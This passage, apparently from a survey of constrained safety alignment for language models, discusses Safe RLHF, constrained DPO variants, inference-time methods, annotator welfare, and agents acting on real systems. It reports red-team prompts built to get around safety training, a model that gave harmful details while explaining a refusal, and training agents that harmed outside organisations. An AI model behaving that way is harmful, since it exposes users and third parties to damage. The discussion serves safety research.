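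The theorem covers only the best possible policy under this formula, not the versions that come before it or a finished model that falls short of the optimum. The limit still applies to the average, so individual answers may exceed it. The researchers chose a moderate weight by experiment and didn't calculate what the theorem would require. On 120 new prompts designed to get around safety training, their model gave 14 unsafe answers and the Safe RLHF model gave 98, according to their own cost model. Human judges found a smaller difference on 1,172 prompts. They preferred the new model's answers for harmlessness in 677 cases and the older model's in 455.

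**Skipping the separate reward and cost models.** *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers that people have ranked, without first training a reward model. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) extends DPO to problems with a cost limit. The method trains one model on the helpfulness rankings, then uses it to train a second on the harmfulness rankings. This takes less memory than Safe RLHF, which trains a reward model and a cost model as well as the language model.

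In the theoretical version, the algorithm produces a sequence of models and adjusts the penalty weight after each one. People label answers from the current model to estimate its cost. At the end, the algorithm picks one model from the sequence at random, and the theorem bounds that model's expected cost.

The expected cost of a randomly picked model is the average over the whole training sequence, so the theorem restricts violations during training only weakly, because models with low costs can offset those that exceed the limit. A second version gives a bonus to answers that the data cover poorly, so that people label more of them. Its bound also applies only to the randomly chosen model. If ordinary users gave the labels, this bonus would send them the answers whose effects the developers knew least about.

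To avoid the expense of collecting new labels in their experiments, Du and colleagues either fixed the penalty weight or adjusted it using the released Safe RLHF cost model. They also describe SafeDPO, a simpler method by Kim and co-authors, which swaps the order of a stored pair when annotators preferred a harmful answer to a safe one. The model writes no new answers while training on stored pairs, so there are no harmful ones to limit until someone tests or releases it.

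**Limiting the whole distribution.** A model can also have a low average cost and still occasionally give very harmful answers. Suppose a reference model has a cost of −4 on 90% of answers and 2 on the rest, for an average of −3.4. A new model has a cost of −5 on 99% of answers and 20 on the remaining 1%. Its average is lower, at −4.75, even though one answer in a hundred is far worse than any the reference model gives.

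*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a constraint that would reject the new model. The constraint, called *first-order stochastic dominance*, requires that at every cost level, the share of answers above that level be no larger than for the reference model. A developer can also give more weight to the worst answers. The constraint is part of the training objective, so versions from early in training may still violate it. It also depends on the choice of reference model, since a model can satisfy it and be no safer than a harmful reference.

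**Adjusting answers at the time of use.** *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method that balances reward against cost while the language model writes its answer, without changing the model's weights. Pandit and colleagues tested a simpler method, in which the model writes up to ten answers and the system chooses among them. Such methods can control what users receive after the model's training has ended. If developers kept adjusting the balance in response to users' reactions, the rule for choosing answers would itself become a policy that learns from live users.

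### Annotators and red-teamers

Annotators do read some of the harmful drafts. In every round of Safe RLHF, they received answers from the latest model. From the second round on, these included answers to prompts that researchers had added because they provoked harmful answers. Dai and colleagues employed 70 annotators through a data company, after testing about 200 candidates. Average pay was an estimated $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, roughly twice the local average or more. The researchers offered regular in-person meetings to reduce stress.

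Unlike users, annotators know that an answer may be harmful, are paid to judge it, and have no reason to follow its advice. This removes most of the danger from a false statement about tablets, but does much less to reduce the distress of reading descriptions of child abuse or suicide. The work also concentrates that distress on a few people. If a round needed labels for 100,000 answers and half were harmful, each of the 70 annotators would read about 700 harmful answers.

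A limit on the model's average cost can't protect the people who read and label its answers, because the cost model has to be trained on harmful examples. As the model improves, red-teamers search for the prompts that still make it fail. Developers therefore have to limit each person's exposure, for instance by capping how many disturbing answers anyone reads in a day. The theoretical version of primal-dual DPO would need particular care, since it requires people to label each answer in its sample several times, for every model in the sequence.

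### Repeated release and retraining

A training run that exposes no users to its intermediate policies can still be one step in a longer process that does expose them. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and co-authors at Anthropic updated their models about once a week with fresh feedback from crowdworkers. If a company released each week's model to the public and trained the next one on users' reactions, each finished model would be an intermediate policy in a sequence $\pi_1,\pi_2,\dots$ trained on live users. The GPT-4o update was a slow example of this process, and Cursor's releases of Composer every five hours are a fast one.

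During red-teaming in Safe RLHF, the model from the first of three rounds sometimes refused a question and then gave harmful details while explaining its refusal. The third-round model did not do so on the same question. The first model's answer helped the developers find a weakness. If they had released that model to gather feedback, the same answer would have been a training-time violation that reached a user.

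Such a company needs the limit to hold for every released version, but not for the drafts between releases. A test like the one by Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues could provide that assurance if the company repeated it before each release and corrected for the number of tests.

The test also assumes that the prompts used in training resemble those users send after release. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues warn that harmful requests may become more common then, or that users may rephrase them to evade detection. Each release gives people a new model to experiment on, so the assumption is likely to become less accurate when the company relies on it most.

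### Agents that can act on real systems

A draft is harmless while it stays inside the training program. But an agent in training may send messages, change files or run commands, and if it has access to real systems, those actions take effect before any cost model scores them. In 2026, agents that AI companies were training or evaluating harmed or exposed organisations that had no part in the work.

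The last step of the blood-pressure example fails for such an agent. The training program can give a harmful action a bad score to make it less likely next time, but it can't undo the action's effects. The people affected may be neither users who accepted terms of service nor annotators who are paid. Such people have no feedback button, so the developers may learn of the harm only if someone else reports it.

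If developers keep the agent in a closed simulation, its actions have no outside effects, so it may be enough for the finished model to meet the limit. They can also have a separate system check each action before it takes effect, although the check may miss something, as a cost model does. When actions affect the outside world, the limit has to hold throughout training, as it does for the news app. OptPess-LP offers such a guarantee, and an agent often has an obvious safe policy of doing nothing. But nobody can list every state of the computers an agent might reach, or set a reliable maximum on the cost of one action.

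Average cost is also a poor measure of rare but serious harms. If one attempt in 100,000 seriously harmed an outsider, a training run of ten million attempts would cause about 100 such harms, yet the average cost per attempt could stay well below the limit throughout training.
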